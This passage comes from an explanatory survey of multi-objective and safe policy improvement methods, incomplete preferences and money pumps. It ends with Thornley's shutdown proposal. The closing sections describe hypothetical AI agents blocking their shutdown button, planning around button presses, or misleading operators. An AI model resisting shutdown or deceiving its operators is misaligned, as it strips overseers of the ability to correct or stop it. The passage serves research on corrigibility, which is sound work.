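The constraint applies to expected values, so an individual run can turn out worse than the baseline. A policy that earns 0 or 12 with equal probability has an expected value of 6, but half the time it earns less than a baseline that always earns 4. A lottery over policies can also satisfy the constraint but select a policy that falls below the baseline. For example, the coin toss between P and Q can select Q, whose expected score on the second function is only 3.

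The agent also needs accurate value estimates for both policies. If it estimated Default's score on the second function as 3 instead of 4, Q would pass the test. Even when the baseline is to do nothing, the agent must predict the result of doing nothing.

The guarantee is worth little if the baseline is bad. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods of "safe" policy improvement assume the baseline is safe. They add a shield that removes actions too likely to lead to an unsafe state. Their method estimates a range for each transition probability from the data and judges every action by the worst case within those ranges. In most of their tests on four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance. But someone must specify the unsafe states in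 advance, and the method requires knowing which transitions are possible.

Finally, the agent may earn much less than the best policy would. If the first reward function is the true one, Q earns 9. The best lottery the constraint allows earns 7.5, and the best deterministic policy it allows earns 6.

### Maximising the smallest gain

An agent can do more than avoid losses. It can look for the policy whose smallest gain over the baseline,

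minᵢ (Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(b)),

is as large as possible. The baseline itself has a smallest gain of zero, so the best policy cannot have a negative one, and it automatically satisfies the constraint. If the unknown weights add up to 1, the true gain is a weighted average of the gains on the individual functions and cannot be less than the smallest of them. The maximum is therefore the largest improvement that the agent can guarantee without knowing the weights.

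In the running example, Default scores 4 on every function, so a policy's smallest gain is its worst value minus 4, and the criterion makes the same choices as maximin. If the agent may randomise, it again tosses a coin between Q and S, and this lottery gains at least 0.5 on every function. Adding a constant to a function does not affect the choice, because the constant cancels, but changing the function's units does. If the scores on the second function were ten times as large, the best lottery would choose Q with a probability of about 65% instead of 50%, and it would still gain on every function.

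Syed and Schapire apply this idea to apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns a task by watching an expert. The expert's policy is the baseline. The agent does not know the true reward, but it knows k features of each state, such as a car's speed, and assumes that the reward is a weighted average of them. Each feature thus acts as a reward function. Abbeel and Ng's earlier projection algorithm finds a policy with almost the same feature totals as the expert's. This ensures that the agent does almost as well as the expert, but hardly any better.

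Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst against the expert. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and then repeats three steps:

1. Find a policy that is optimal for the current weights.
2. Compute how much this policy gains or loses on each feature relative to the expert.
3. Shift weight from the features on which it does well to those on which it does badly.

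After the last round, the agent picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds sufficient for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with k. If γ = 0.9 and features range from −1 to 1, totals lie between −10 and 10. With no other sources of error, 495 rounds are then enough to come within 3 points of the largest achievable minimum gain with three features, and 1,531 rounds are enough with thirty.

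Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this behaviour, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed without collisions and stayed on the road. A second expert drove at top speed and ignored collisions, with 1.1 per second. Syed and Schapire's algorithm kept the speed and reduced collisions to 0.5 per second.

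The second result also shows why a tie-break is useful. No policy can drive faster than an expert that is always at top speed, so the smallest gain over the expert cannot exceed zero. The expert's own policy already achieves zero, so the criterion does not favour policies with fewer collisions. A Pareto step would favour them, as long as they were no worse on speed or staying on the road.

Without an expert, the algorithm sets the expert's totals to zero, so the criterion becomes maximin. Maximin is sensitive to added constants because it compares every policy with this implicit baseline of zero, and a constant changes the policies' totals but not the baseline.

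Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative if the designers do not know whether the feature is good or bad. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other. If the designers do this for every feature, the highest minimum gain over the expert is exactly zero, and the agent can only imitate the expert.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

The same comparison works when the agent knows the reward but not the transition probabilities. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a set of models that might be correct and look for the policy that maximises

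min over models m of [V(π, m) − V(b, m)].

Each possible model takes the place of a reward function, and the baseline again guarantees a result of at least zero. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

A new policy should be compared with the baseline under the same model. A common alternative accepts a new policy only if its worst value over all models is at least as high as the baseline's best value. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the optimal policy earns 11 under one model and −9 under another, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The optimal policy is 1 point better under either model, but the common test rejects it because its worst value, −9, is below the baseline's best value, 10. The test would also reject the baseline compared with itself, since its worst value is −10.

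Another of their examples shows how randomising can help. The baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other, while deterministic policies can earn (3, 1) or (2, 2). Both are Pareto improvements, but each leaves the return under one model unchanged, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a coin toss averages (2.5, 1.5), half a point better than the baseline under both models.

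Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding the worst model for a given policy. This is because a single model determines the values of both the new policy and the baseline, so the search has to find a model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. The problem becomes tractable if the agent knows exactly what happens after each of the baseline's actions. The baseline's value is then the same under every remaining model, and the agent only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case value.

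Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation by treating the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline, and that errors often affect both policies alike. The strict guarantee no longer holds if the estimates are wrong. In a test on a model of customers using a website, the method still improved on the baseline even with few samples, although the samples came from a random policy and not from the baseline. Planning as if the estimated model were correct sometimes did much worse than the baseline. In a second test, on buying and selling energy with a battery, the approximation performed best in most cases.

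They also prove a bound on how far the exact solution can fall short of the optimal policy. One part of the bound is the baseline's own shortfall. The other is proportional to the model's errors along the paths that the optimal policy and the baseline take, so the shortfall disappears as the model becomes accurate. This does not hold with several reward functions. In the running example, the agent knows every value exactly, but the constraint still excludes Q.

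A rule that compares policies with a baseline keeps the baseline when the agent is uncertain enough. *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (2024) describes this for controllers, which adjust a system's input in response to its output. In that paper, ordinary worst-case design can select a very cautious controller that barely responds, while the baseline comparison keeps the existing controller unless another is sure to do better. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar rule for choosing treatments when hidden factors may have distorted the data. If the possible effects of treatment for a given type of person range from harmful to beneficial, the optimal rule leaves the baseline decision for that type unchanged. Whether this caution is sensible depends on the baseline, because the rule also keeps a harmful practice when the evidence against it is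 inconclusive.

### Learning an improvement from past data

In many applications, the agent has only data collected under the baseline. The usual goal is then to find a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, performs worse than the baseline by at most a small amount ζ. Galesloot and colleagues point out that, because of this allowance, the new policy need not improve on the baseline, and that a tight guarantee requires a prohibitive amount of data.

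*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends this goal to several reward functions. The user chooses the weights, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum while requiring that, with high probability, no function falls more than ζ below the baseline. If the requirement applied only to the weighted sum, a large gain on one function could offset a loss on another, as happens when Q beats Default on total score. Separate requirements let users experiment with weights while keeping the same limit on each function's loss.

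The algorithm, S-OPT, first estimates the model from the data. It then calculates a bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities for each action a in each state s:

e(s, a) = √( (2/n) · ln( 2 · |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ′ ) )

Here n is the number of times the data contain that action in that state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ′ is the permitted probability that at least one of these bounds is wrong. With 100 states, 4 actions and δ′ = 0.1, lowering the bound to 0.1 for a single action in a single state takes about 15,700 observations of that action in that state. Additional reward functions barely increase the amount of data needed.

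In each state, S-OPT solves a small linear programme for the action probabilities π(a|s). It maximises the weighted sum subject to two conditions:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − b(a|s)| ≤ κ

Σₐ π(a|s) · Aᵢ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every reward function i

The first condition limits departures from the baseline where data are scarce. If the budget κ is 0.1 and the error bound is 1 for each of two actions, the agent can move 5 percentage points of probability from one to the other. If the bound is 0.1 for each, it can move 50 points.

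The second condition uses the advantage Aᵢ(s, a), the change in value on the i-th function if the agent takes action a once in state s and otherwise follows the baseline. The condition ensures that, in the estimated model, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on any function. It is stricter than necessary for this, because it forbids a loss in one state even if gains in other states would make up for it.

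Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss on each reward function is at most κ·v_max/(1−γ), where v_max is the highest possible value. This bound is weak when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, it is ten times v_max, although two policies' values can differ by at most twice v_max. The case for using the algorithm at such settings therefore depends on experiments.

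The first test used 100 randomly generated 10 × 10 grids. One reward function was for crossing the grid quickly, and the other was for avoiding pits. The baseline was a mixture of an optimal and a random policy, and the data contained between 10 and 2,000 of its trajectories. The new policy failed if it did worse than the baseline on either reward function.

Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data there was. Adding only the advantage condition helped just when there were many journeys to learn from. S-OPT kept failures below the 10% target with a suitable budget, but a looser budget led to more failures. H-OPT, a second method that tests candidate policies on held-out data and returns the baseline if none passes, also stayed below the target. With a well-chosen budget, S-OPT improved more on the baseline than H-OPT did with the same data. In further tests, both methods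 still found improvements with up to 17 reward functions, but with more they mostly found none.

The second experiment used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The baseline was the clinicians' practice, and the actions were 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One reward function gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death. The other subtracted 10 points for each treatment that clinicians had used fewer than ten times in similar patients. The table shows the estimated results for three choices of weights.

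| Policy | Weights on survival and on avoiding rare treatments | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | none | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum only | 1 and 0 | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| S-OPT | 1 and 0 | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Weighted sum only | 1 and 1 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| S-OPT | 1 and 1 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| Weighted sum only | 0 and 1 | 58.27 | 0.04 |
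| S-OPT | 0 and 1 | 76.07 | 0.07 |

With all the weight on one function, maximising the weighted sum gave worse results on the other than the clinicians did. S-OPT avoided this for every choice of weights, but its policy for the weights 1 and 0 is far from efficient. According to the same estimates, its policy for the weights 1 and 1 has a much higher survival score and a much lower penalty. The policy for 1 and 0 therefore satisfies the baseline constraint but does much worse than it could on both functions, including the one that the user asked it to maximise. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their solutions are optimal.

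The estimates are uncertain because they come from records of other treatment decisions, and nobody tried the new policies on patients. A survival score of 97.68 out of 100 probably reflects errors in the estimate more than better treatment. In this experiment, the researchers also set δ to 1, which leaves no formal guarantee, and chose κ by its performance on a separate group of patients. They warn against treating the results as evidence that the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

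Still, the second reward function prevented some implausible recommendations. In 722 of the 750 patient states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors. A policy trained only on survival recommended them in 562 of these states, compared with 93 for S-OPT with equal weights. Penalising rare treatments also worked better than deleting them from the data. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment with fewer than 100 uses, a policy trained only on survival scored 11.26, while the clinicians scored 65.95. Keeping the data and penalising the same treatments gave a score of 86.75.

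### Goals and guardrails

Companies often want to improve one outcome without harming others. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the goal outcome and the others guardrail outcomes. Its method chooses from a finite list of candidate policies for single decisions, such as whether to send a customer a text message. Each guardrail outcome has a tolerance, the share of the baseline's value that the company is willing to give up. The probability that the selected policy exceeds one or more tolerances must be at most α.

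A tolerance of 25% on the second reward function would let Q pass in the running example, since 3 is 75% of Default's 4. Proportional tolerances are unaffected by a change of units, but they depend on the scale's zero point. Adding 6 points to every score on the second function would raise the allowed loss from 1 point to 2.5.

When thousands of policies are compared, the top one may look best only by chance. One remedy is to select a policy on part of the data and test it on the rest, which leaves less data for each step. Another, the Bonferroni correction, uses all the data but requires stronger evidence for each policy as the number of policies tested grows. With many candidates, it can be very hard for any of them to pass.

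SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) first shortens the list of candidate policies. For each candidate, it makes a cautious estimate of the margin on the guardrail closest to being breached. It adds random noise to this margin and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold. The noise prevents any single observation from having much influence on the shortlist, which limits the bias from using the same data twice. SNPL then tests the shortlisted policies on the full data, with a stricter error level to correct for the remaining bias. It returns the passing policy with the best estimated goal outcome, or the baseline if none passes.

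Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to retain more users by sending text messages. The policy had to at least maintain retention and could increase messaging costs by up to 50%. The data had about 13,000 observations, and the differences between the 2,949 candidate policies were small compared with the noise. The researchers drew repeated samples from these observations and set α at 10%. With samples of 12,000, the version of SNPL whose guarantee holds at any sample size found a policy to replace the baseline 99.3% of the time, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. SNPL's average improvement in retention was 150% greater than that of the best alternative, and none of the policies it returned broke a guardrail.

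SNPL did worse in simulations where the differences between policies were easier to detect. The table shows how often three methods replaced the baseline in samples of 1,000. No method returned a policy that broke a guardrail.

| Number of candidate policies | SNPL | Bonferroni correction | Selection on 25% of the data, testing on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.6% | 62.6% | 46.6% |
| 1,000 | 22.6% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
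| 2,500 | 20.0% | 54.3% | 51.3% |

SNPL's noise helps when the evidence is weak and there are many candidates, but it makes SNPL less likely to find an improvement when simpler tests can already identify good policies. In these simulations, SNPL kept the baseline about four times out of five, while the simpler methods found a safe improvement in roughly half the samples.

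## Does the rule still work when decisions are made one at a time?

An agent can apply the baseline test and the Pareto tie-break once, to whole policies, or again at every decision, and the results can differ. Suppose an agent with two reward functions passes through two states, with no discounting. In each state it can take a default action worth (1, 1). The first state also offers an action worth (4, 0), and the second offers one worth (0, 4).

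If the agent applies the baseline test at each step, it rejects both alternatives. The action worth (4, 0) scores lower than the default on the second function, and the action worth (0, 4) scores lower on the first. The agent therefore takes the default twice and ends with (2, 2). If it compared whole plans instead, it could take each alternative once and end with (4, 4), which is better on both functions.

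| First action | Second action | Total | At least as good as the baseline total of (2, 2)? | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | yes | no |
| (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 4) | (1, 5) | no | yes |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | yes | yes |

Only the plan worth (4, 4) passes both tests, and it beats the baseline by 2 points on each function.

Checking for efficiency at each step would not have prevented the mistake. In each state the default and the alternative are incomparable, so both are efficient, yet choosing the default in both states produces a dominated plan. A loss on one reward function can be worth accepting because of a later gain on the same function, but a test applied to one state at a time leaves out that gain. The state-by-state condition in S-OPT can rule out improvements for the same reason.

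An agent that compares whole plans must also carry out the plan it chooses. Suppose it takes (4, 0) as planned but then applies the baseline test afresh in the second state. It rejects (0, 4), takes the default and ends with (5, 1), which is 1 point below the baseline on the second function. Either testing every step or following the plan would have avoided this loss. If the functions belong to two people, the second person has given up a point and never receives the later gain that was meant to make up for it. The agent can prevent this by comparing its running total on each function with the baseline's. After the first action it is 3 points ahead on the first function and 1 behind on the second, and taking (0, 4) leaves it 2 points ahead on both.

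Sometimes the agent can't be sure the later opportunity will arise. If the second state offers (0, 4) only with probability p, taking both alternatives when possible is worth (5 − p, 1 + 3p) on average. This plan passes the baseline test if p is at least 1/3. At p = 1/2 it is worth (4.5, 2.5) on average, but the agent still ends with (5, 1) half the time.

### Working backwards from the last decision

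Twenty decisions between two actions give 1,048,576 possible plans. For a single reward function, dynamic programming finds the best plan without comparing them all. The agent finds the best action at the last decision, then the best action at the decision before it, given what it will do afterwards, and so on back to the start.

De Cooman and Troffaes (2005), in *Dynamic Programming for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, asked when this method still works if the gains depend on an unknown state of the world. In their model, the agent does know where each action leads. If each possible state of the world stands for one reward function, the gain from a plan is a value vector.

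The method has been proved to work for undominated plans, provided the agent keeps every undominated continuation and not just one. In the example, (1, 1) and (0, 4) are both efficient in the second state, so the agent keeps both. It then combines each with each action in the first state, which gives the four totals in the table. Finally, it discards (2, 2).

Adding the same rewards to two plans does not change whether one dominates the other, and the method relies on this. If one continuation dominates another, it still does so after any shared beginning, so an efficient plan never contains a dominated continuation. The agent can also safely forget the plans it discards. Each is dominated by a plan that the agent keeps, so removing them cannot make a dominated plan look efficient. De Cooman and Troffaes prove this for compact sets of gains, which include all finite ones.

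The savings can be large. If the two-state example repeats ten times, the million or so plans have only 21 efficient value vectors, and the agent has to keep at most 21 at any stage. But there may be no savings. If the agent chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1), then between (2, 0) and (0, 2), then between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and so on, every plan is efficient, so the agent can't discard any.

Working backwards from the last decision can lead to the wrong plan under maximin. In one of de Cooman and Troffaes's examples, an agent first receives (2, 0) and then chooses between (0, −1) and (−2, 0). The totals are (2, −1) and (0, 0), so maximin selects the plan that ends with (−2, 0). But an agent that considers the last decision on its own chooses (0, −1), because its worst value is −1 rather than −2, and ends with a total of (2, −1) instead of (0, 0).

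The method fails because a plan's worst value can differ from the sum of its steps' worst values. The steps of the better plan have worst values of 0 and −2, but the whole plan has a worst value of 0, because the 2 points from the first step offset the later loss. De Cooman and Troffaes show that maximin works when a separate unknown determines the gain at each step and the worst-case expectations add up, as they do under several notions of independence. These conditions usually don't hold for an agent that is unsure which reward function is right, because the same function applies at every step.

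The baseline test has the same problem as maximin. The action worth (0, 4) fails the test when judged alone but passes as part of the plan worth (4, 4). The agent can avoid this by working backwards to find the efficient plans, then comparing their totals with the baseline. This reverses the usual order of the two stages, but the order doesn't affect the result when the test sets a minimum for each value.

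De Cooman and Troffaes also give the example of an investor who divides money between two companies. One company's productivity adds between 0% and 30% to the money invested in it, and the other's adds between 10% and 20%. The state of the economy shifts both returns by the same amount, between −10 and +20 percentage points, and uninvested money keeps 85% to 95% of its value. Working backwards, the investor first finds that any money left after investing in the first company should go to the second, which at worst returns the full amount. One step earlier, every split between the companies is acceptable because either may do better, so the investor learns only that all the money should be invested.

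The same approach works for actions with random results if the agent knows the probabilities, because expected values can also be added. But the number of possible courses of events can grow very quickly, which is one reason de Cooman and Troffaes consider only actions with known results.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Dynamic Programming and Subtree Perfectness for Deterministic Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Rewards*, found the exact conditions. Working backwards always gives the same plans as comparing whole plans if, and only if, the choice rule has three properties:

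- Removing unacceptable options does not change which options are acceptable.
- An acceptable option stays acceptable when other options become unavailable.
- Adding the same gain to every option does not make an unacceptable one acceptable.

Efficiency has all three properties, but maximin and interval dominance lack the last. Interval dominance rejects an option when its best value is below another option's worst value.

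Huntley and Troffaes also study a stronger property, subtree perfectness. It requires that whenever an acceptable plan reaches a later decision, the acceptable ways to continue are the same as if the agent had started there. Maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights has this property, but efficiency does not. In the two-state example, an agent that has taken the default in the first state must continue with (0, 4) to complete an efficient plan. If it considers only the second state, it finds the default efficient too, and may end with (2, 2). So the agent can safely find a plan by working backwards, but it may still end with an inefficient total if it chooses again at each decision without regard to the plan.

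### A series of trades that ends in a loss

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent has two reward functions and three options: A+ is worth (3, 1), A is worth (2, 1) and B is worth (0, 4). A+ dominates A, and B is incomparable with both.

The agent starts with A+ and can trade it for B. The rule permits this because B scores 3 points lower on the first function but 3 points higher on the second. The agent can then trade B for A, which the rule also permits because A scores 2 points higher on the first function but 3 points lower on the second. The agent ends with A, which scores one point lower than A+ on the first function and the same on the second.

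An agent that maximizes a single weighted sum with positive weights cannot reach this result, because no weights justify both trades. To accept the first trade, the agent must give the second function at least as much weight as the first. To accept the second trade, it must give the first function at least one and a half times as much weight as the second.

The agent could refuse either trade without acting against its preferences. It could avoid the loss by accepting a trade only if the new option dominates what it has. A lower score on any one reward function is then enough to rule out a trade, as in what the economist Truman Bewley calls inertia. An agent that follows this rule keeps A+ and never ends up with something worse than it started with.

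But the veto makes the agent miss gains. Suppose it starts with A, and can trade A for B and then B for A+. It refuses the first trade because its score on the first function would fall from 2 to 0, so it keeps A when it could have had A+. This is the same mistake as in the two-state example, with the agent's current holding in place of the default.

### Do missed gains push agents towards complete preferences?

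The debate over this problem grew out of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to train AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown (*The Shutdown Problem*, 2024). The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell objected to a 2023 version, arguing that agents with incomplete preferences miss gains and therefore have a reason to complete their preferences.

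They illustrate this with two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy least of the three and the other likes it most. The first person vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom. If each gives up that veto, they can move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

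Suppose an agent faces the options from the money pump and starts with A or B with equal probability. It then receives an offer of B if it has A, or of A+ if it has B. With vetoes, it refuses either offer, and its value vector is (1, 2.5). If it commits in advance to accept either offer, it ends with B or A+ with equal probability, so B is as likely as before and A+ replaces A. Its value vector is then (1.5, 2.5).

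When some offers are rarer than others, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose it receives the offer of B only half the time when it has A. Accepting every offer would then be worth (2, 1.75), which is worse than the vetoes on the second function. But if the agent accepts every offer of B and half the offers of A+, the result is (1.25, 2.5), which dominates that of the vetoes.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make a commitment like this whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, which is the pattern the sweetening test detects. They also show that a single utility function can represent preferences without this pattern. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent would agree to replace them with more complete ones. Their argument assumes that the relevant trades have some chance of occurring.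 If the preferences belong to several parties, as in the pizza example, the parties must also agree on how likely the trades are.

Thornley replied that the problem comes from the veto, not from incomplete preferences. He suggested that an agent should instead reject any sequence of trades that another available sequence dominates, and may choose freely among the rest. This rule applies Pareto efficiency to whole plans. An agent that follows it already accepts the trades that lead from A to A+ in Wentworth and Lorell's argument, so a commitment would add nothing. Its preferences can stay incomplete, because it may still choose either A+ or B when both are available.

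Thornley adds that an agent that does not look ahead has no reason to change its preferences either. It never learns that it could have had A+, so it does not regret missing it. But he accepts that a designer or training process that looks ahead could give such an agent complete preferences to improve its results.

Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose an agent has A and can trade it for B, and will then be offered A+ with probability p. The plan of trading for B and accepting A+ if possible is worth (3p, 4 − 3p). This plan dominates keeping A if p is at least 2/3. If p is lower, the plan is worth less than A on the first function, so the agent may reasonably keep A.

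Always favouring a plan that may turn out better than the alternative and cannot turn out worse leads to circular preferences. This rule would make keeping A a mistake even at p = 1/2, because the other plan ends with A+, which is better than A, or with B, which is not worse. But suppose B+ is slightly better than B, and A− and B− are slightly worse than A and B respectively. The rule then ranks B above a lottery between A+ and B−, that lottery above A, A above a lottery between A− and B+, and that second lottery above B. Comparing expected values avoids this circularity.

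Comparing expected values can also require an agent to choose one option over another when their actual outcomes are sure to be incomparable. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two boxes contains A and which contains B, and the left box gets an extra 0.1 points on the first function. However the coin lands, the contents of the two boxes are incomparable. But before the agent knows the result, the left box has an expected value of (1.1, 2.5) and the right box (1, 2.5). *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that the agent must prefer the left box, because both boxes have the same chances of containing A or B and the left box improves either one. The opposing view permits either choice, because neither box can turn out worse than the other. An agent that judges plans by their value vectors will choose the left box, as the first view requires.

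### A rule for choosing among plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned the idea of comparing plans into a formal rule and proved that the rule avoids dominated results. The rule builds on strong maximality, from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under strong maximality, the agent eliminates every option that it ranks below another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. With value vectors, the second step removes nothing new, because two options with the same vector are either both dominated or both efficient, so strong maximality is the same as Pareto efficiency.

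Petersen's rule is called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given decision if it meets two conditions:

(a) It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.

(b) No other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier decision.

In the money pump, suppose the agent has traded A+ for B and can now trade B for A. A and B both meet condition (a), since they are incomparable and A+ is no longer available. But at the start, only B was acceptable, because A+ dominated A. Condition (b) rules out A for this reason, so the agent keeps B. Condition (b) only breaks ties among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

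Petersen tests the rule on three kinds of agent that decision theorists distinguish.

| Agent | How it chooses | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | At each decision, it picks a permissible plan and starts on it, but it may switch later | A plan that is permissible now remains permissible later, and the agent never ends with a dominated plan |
| Sophisticated | It works backwards from the last decision and considers each permissible continuation in turn | The same |
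| Resolute | It picks a plan at the start and keeps to it | It never carries out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view |

When chance is involved, naive choice needs the extra assumption that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The assumption fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. Sophisticated choice does not need this assumption, but it needs condition (b). Petersen proves that strong maximality alone can lead a sophisticated agent to a dominated outcome. For resolute choice, the result follows directly from the definition.

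The proofs also assume that the agent ranks plans the same way as it moves through the decision problem, and that it values a plan with chance events by averaging over their outcomes. Its preferences must also be Suzumura consistent. If a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, leads back to its start, then none of the preferences in the chain can be strict. Preferences based on value vectors always meet this last condition.

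A drawback of the rule is that the agent must remember which options it has given up. An agent offered A or B may normally take either, but if it gave up A+ for B earlier, it may not then swap B for A. Two agents with the same preferences and options can therefore be permitted different choices because of their pasts. Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion using a series of choices between diving and safari holidays. He argues that agents with incomplete preferences can still act rationally over time, but that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than philosophers usually assume.

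Dynamic Strong Maximality does not by itself protect a baseline. In the two-state example, (5, 1) is efficient, so an agent that has taken (4, 0) may continue with the default and leave the second function below the baseline. Condition (b) rules this out if a plan must also pass the baseline test to count as acceptable at the start, because the plan worth (4, 4) then qualifies and the plan worth (5, 1) does not.

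### Does choosing a plan complete the preferences anyway?

Avoiding dominated plans might make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect known in this debate as trammelling. Petersen defines it as a process in which repeated choices reduce the set of permissible options, so that the agent eventually has to choose between options it considers incomparable.

If the agent can randomise, the weighted-sum theorem implies that an observer who sees it follow one efficient policy can explain everything it does with a single set of weights on the reward functions. The observer doesn't need to assume that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

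Petersen replies that what an agent does is different from what it must do. A mule that cannot compare hay with water picks one at random and starts walking. We can then predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. The same is true of an agent that picks one of several permissible plans.

The weights that explain one choice may also fail to predict another. Suppose an agent may choose either A+ or B, and is later offered a third option, B+, worth (0, 5). It may still choose A+, although any positive weights that made A+ and B tie would favour B+.

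Petersen argues that an agent that knows its decision problem, or at least has probabilities for what may happen, settles everything when it chooses a plan at the start, so later decisions add no trammelling. This argument is conceptual, but he proves formal results for agents that fail to foresee some of their later decisions. If those decisions offer only outcomes the agent already knew about, its choice remains as free as before.

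Trammelling can occur when new outcomes appear. If an agent chooses B over A+ and only then discovers that it could trade B for A, it must keep B to avoid ending with something worse than the A+ it gave up, even though B and A are incomparable. Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. If the options can be divided into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same class, at least as many options stay open as there are classes. In this example, A+ and A form one class and B another, and the agent remains free to choose between A+ and B.

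This limit holds only if comparability is transitive, which it often isn't for value vectors. In the running example, P and S are both comparable with Default but not with each other, so the five policies do not divide into classes. A weaker result still applies. The agent remains free to choose among mutually incomparable options that no other option dominates, such as P, Q and S. Both results leave out chance events, but Petersen expects that including them would not change the main conclusions.

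Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that what matters for an AI system that should accept shutdown is what it does after choosing a plan, not how many plans it could have chosen. An agent might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then prevent its operators from pressing it. In his view, Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the start. Wentworth would want to see a gap in the agent's revealed preferences, meaning that it never spends resources to make a press more or less likely, but still pursues better outcomes both when the button is pressed and when it isn't.

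The trades from A to B and then to A+ show why this is hard. An agent that compares whole plans must give up A, since keeping it is dominated, so it has to trade A for B although it has no preference between them. If nobody pressed the button in A and A+ but somebody did in B, the agent would have to influence the button as part of its plan. Petersen points out that after the first trade the agent may either keep B or continue to A+, so it has no reason to favour either final outcome. But it must still make the first trade, which already affects the button.

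Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown. His results counter the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to dominated choices. Whether an agent leaves its shutdown button alone depends on which options it can compare and on what else its designers require of it.

### Thornley's shutdown proposal

Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do not try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. His proposed agents have no preference between courses of events that last for different lengths of time before shutdown, but they can prefer one course of events to another of the same length.

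He adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. For each possible shutdown time, the agent calculates an action's expected utility given shutdown at that time. It treats each shutdown time as a reward function, and must prefer one action to another if the first dominates the second on these values. Because each value assumes a particular shutdown time, the probabilities of the different times do not affect the comparison.

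Thornley gives an example in which an agent can leave its button alone or pay a small cost to block it.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Overall expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected utility blocks the button because it gains from a later shutdown. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent must not block it, since (1, 3) dominates (0, 2).

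This is also Thornley's answer to the worry about trammelling. Trammelling can create a preference where the agent had none, but it does not reverse an existing one. If resisting shutdown always takes resources that the agent could instead use to do better for at least one shutdown time without doing worse for any other, the agent already prefers not to resist.

That condition may not always hold. If the agent has spare computing time, resisting could take nothing away from its goals, and it would then have no preference between blocking the button and leaving it alone. Resisting could even benefit the agent. For example, misleading the operators might take fewer resources than gathering accurate information for them, which would leave more for the agent's goals. If blocking the button were worth (1, 3.5) in the example, it would dominate leaving the button alone, and Timestep Dominance would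 require the agent to block it.

Timestep Dominance also gives an agent no reason to make many useful investments. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now for a large gain later. Investing yields 0 points if shutdown comes early and 7 if it comes late, while not investing yields 1 and 3. Neither action is better in both cases, so neither dominates, and the agent may choose either. Thornley has acknowledged that a useful agent would need further principles.

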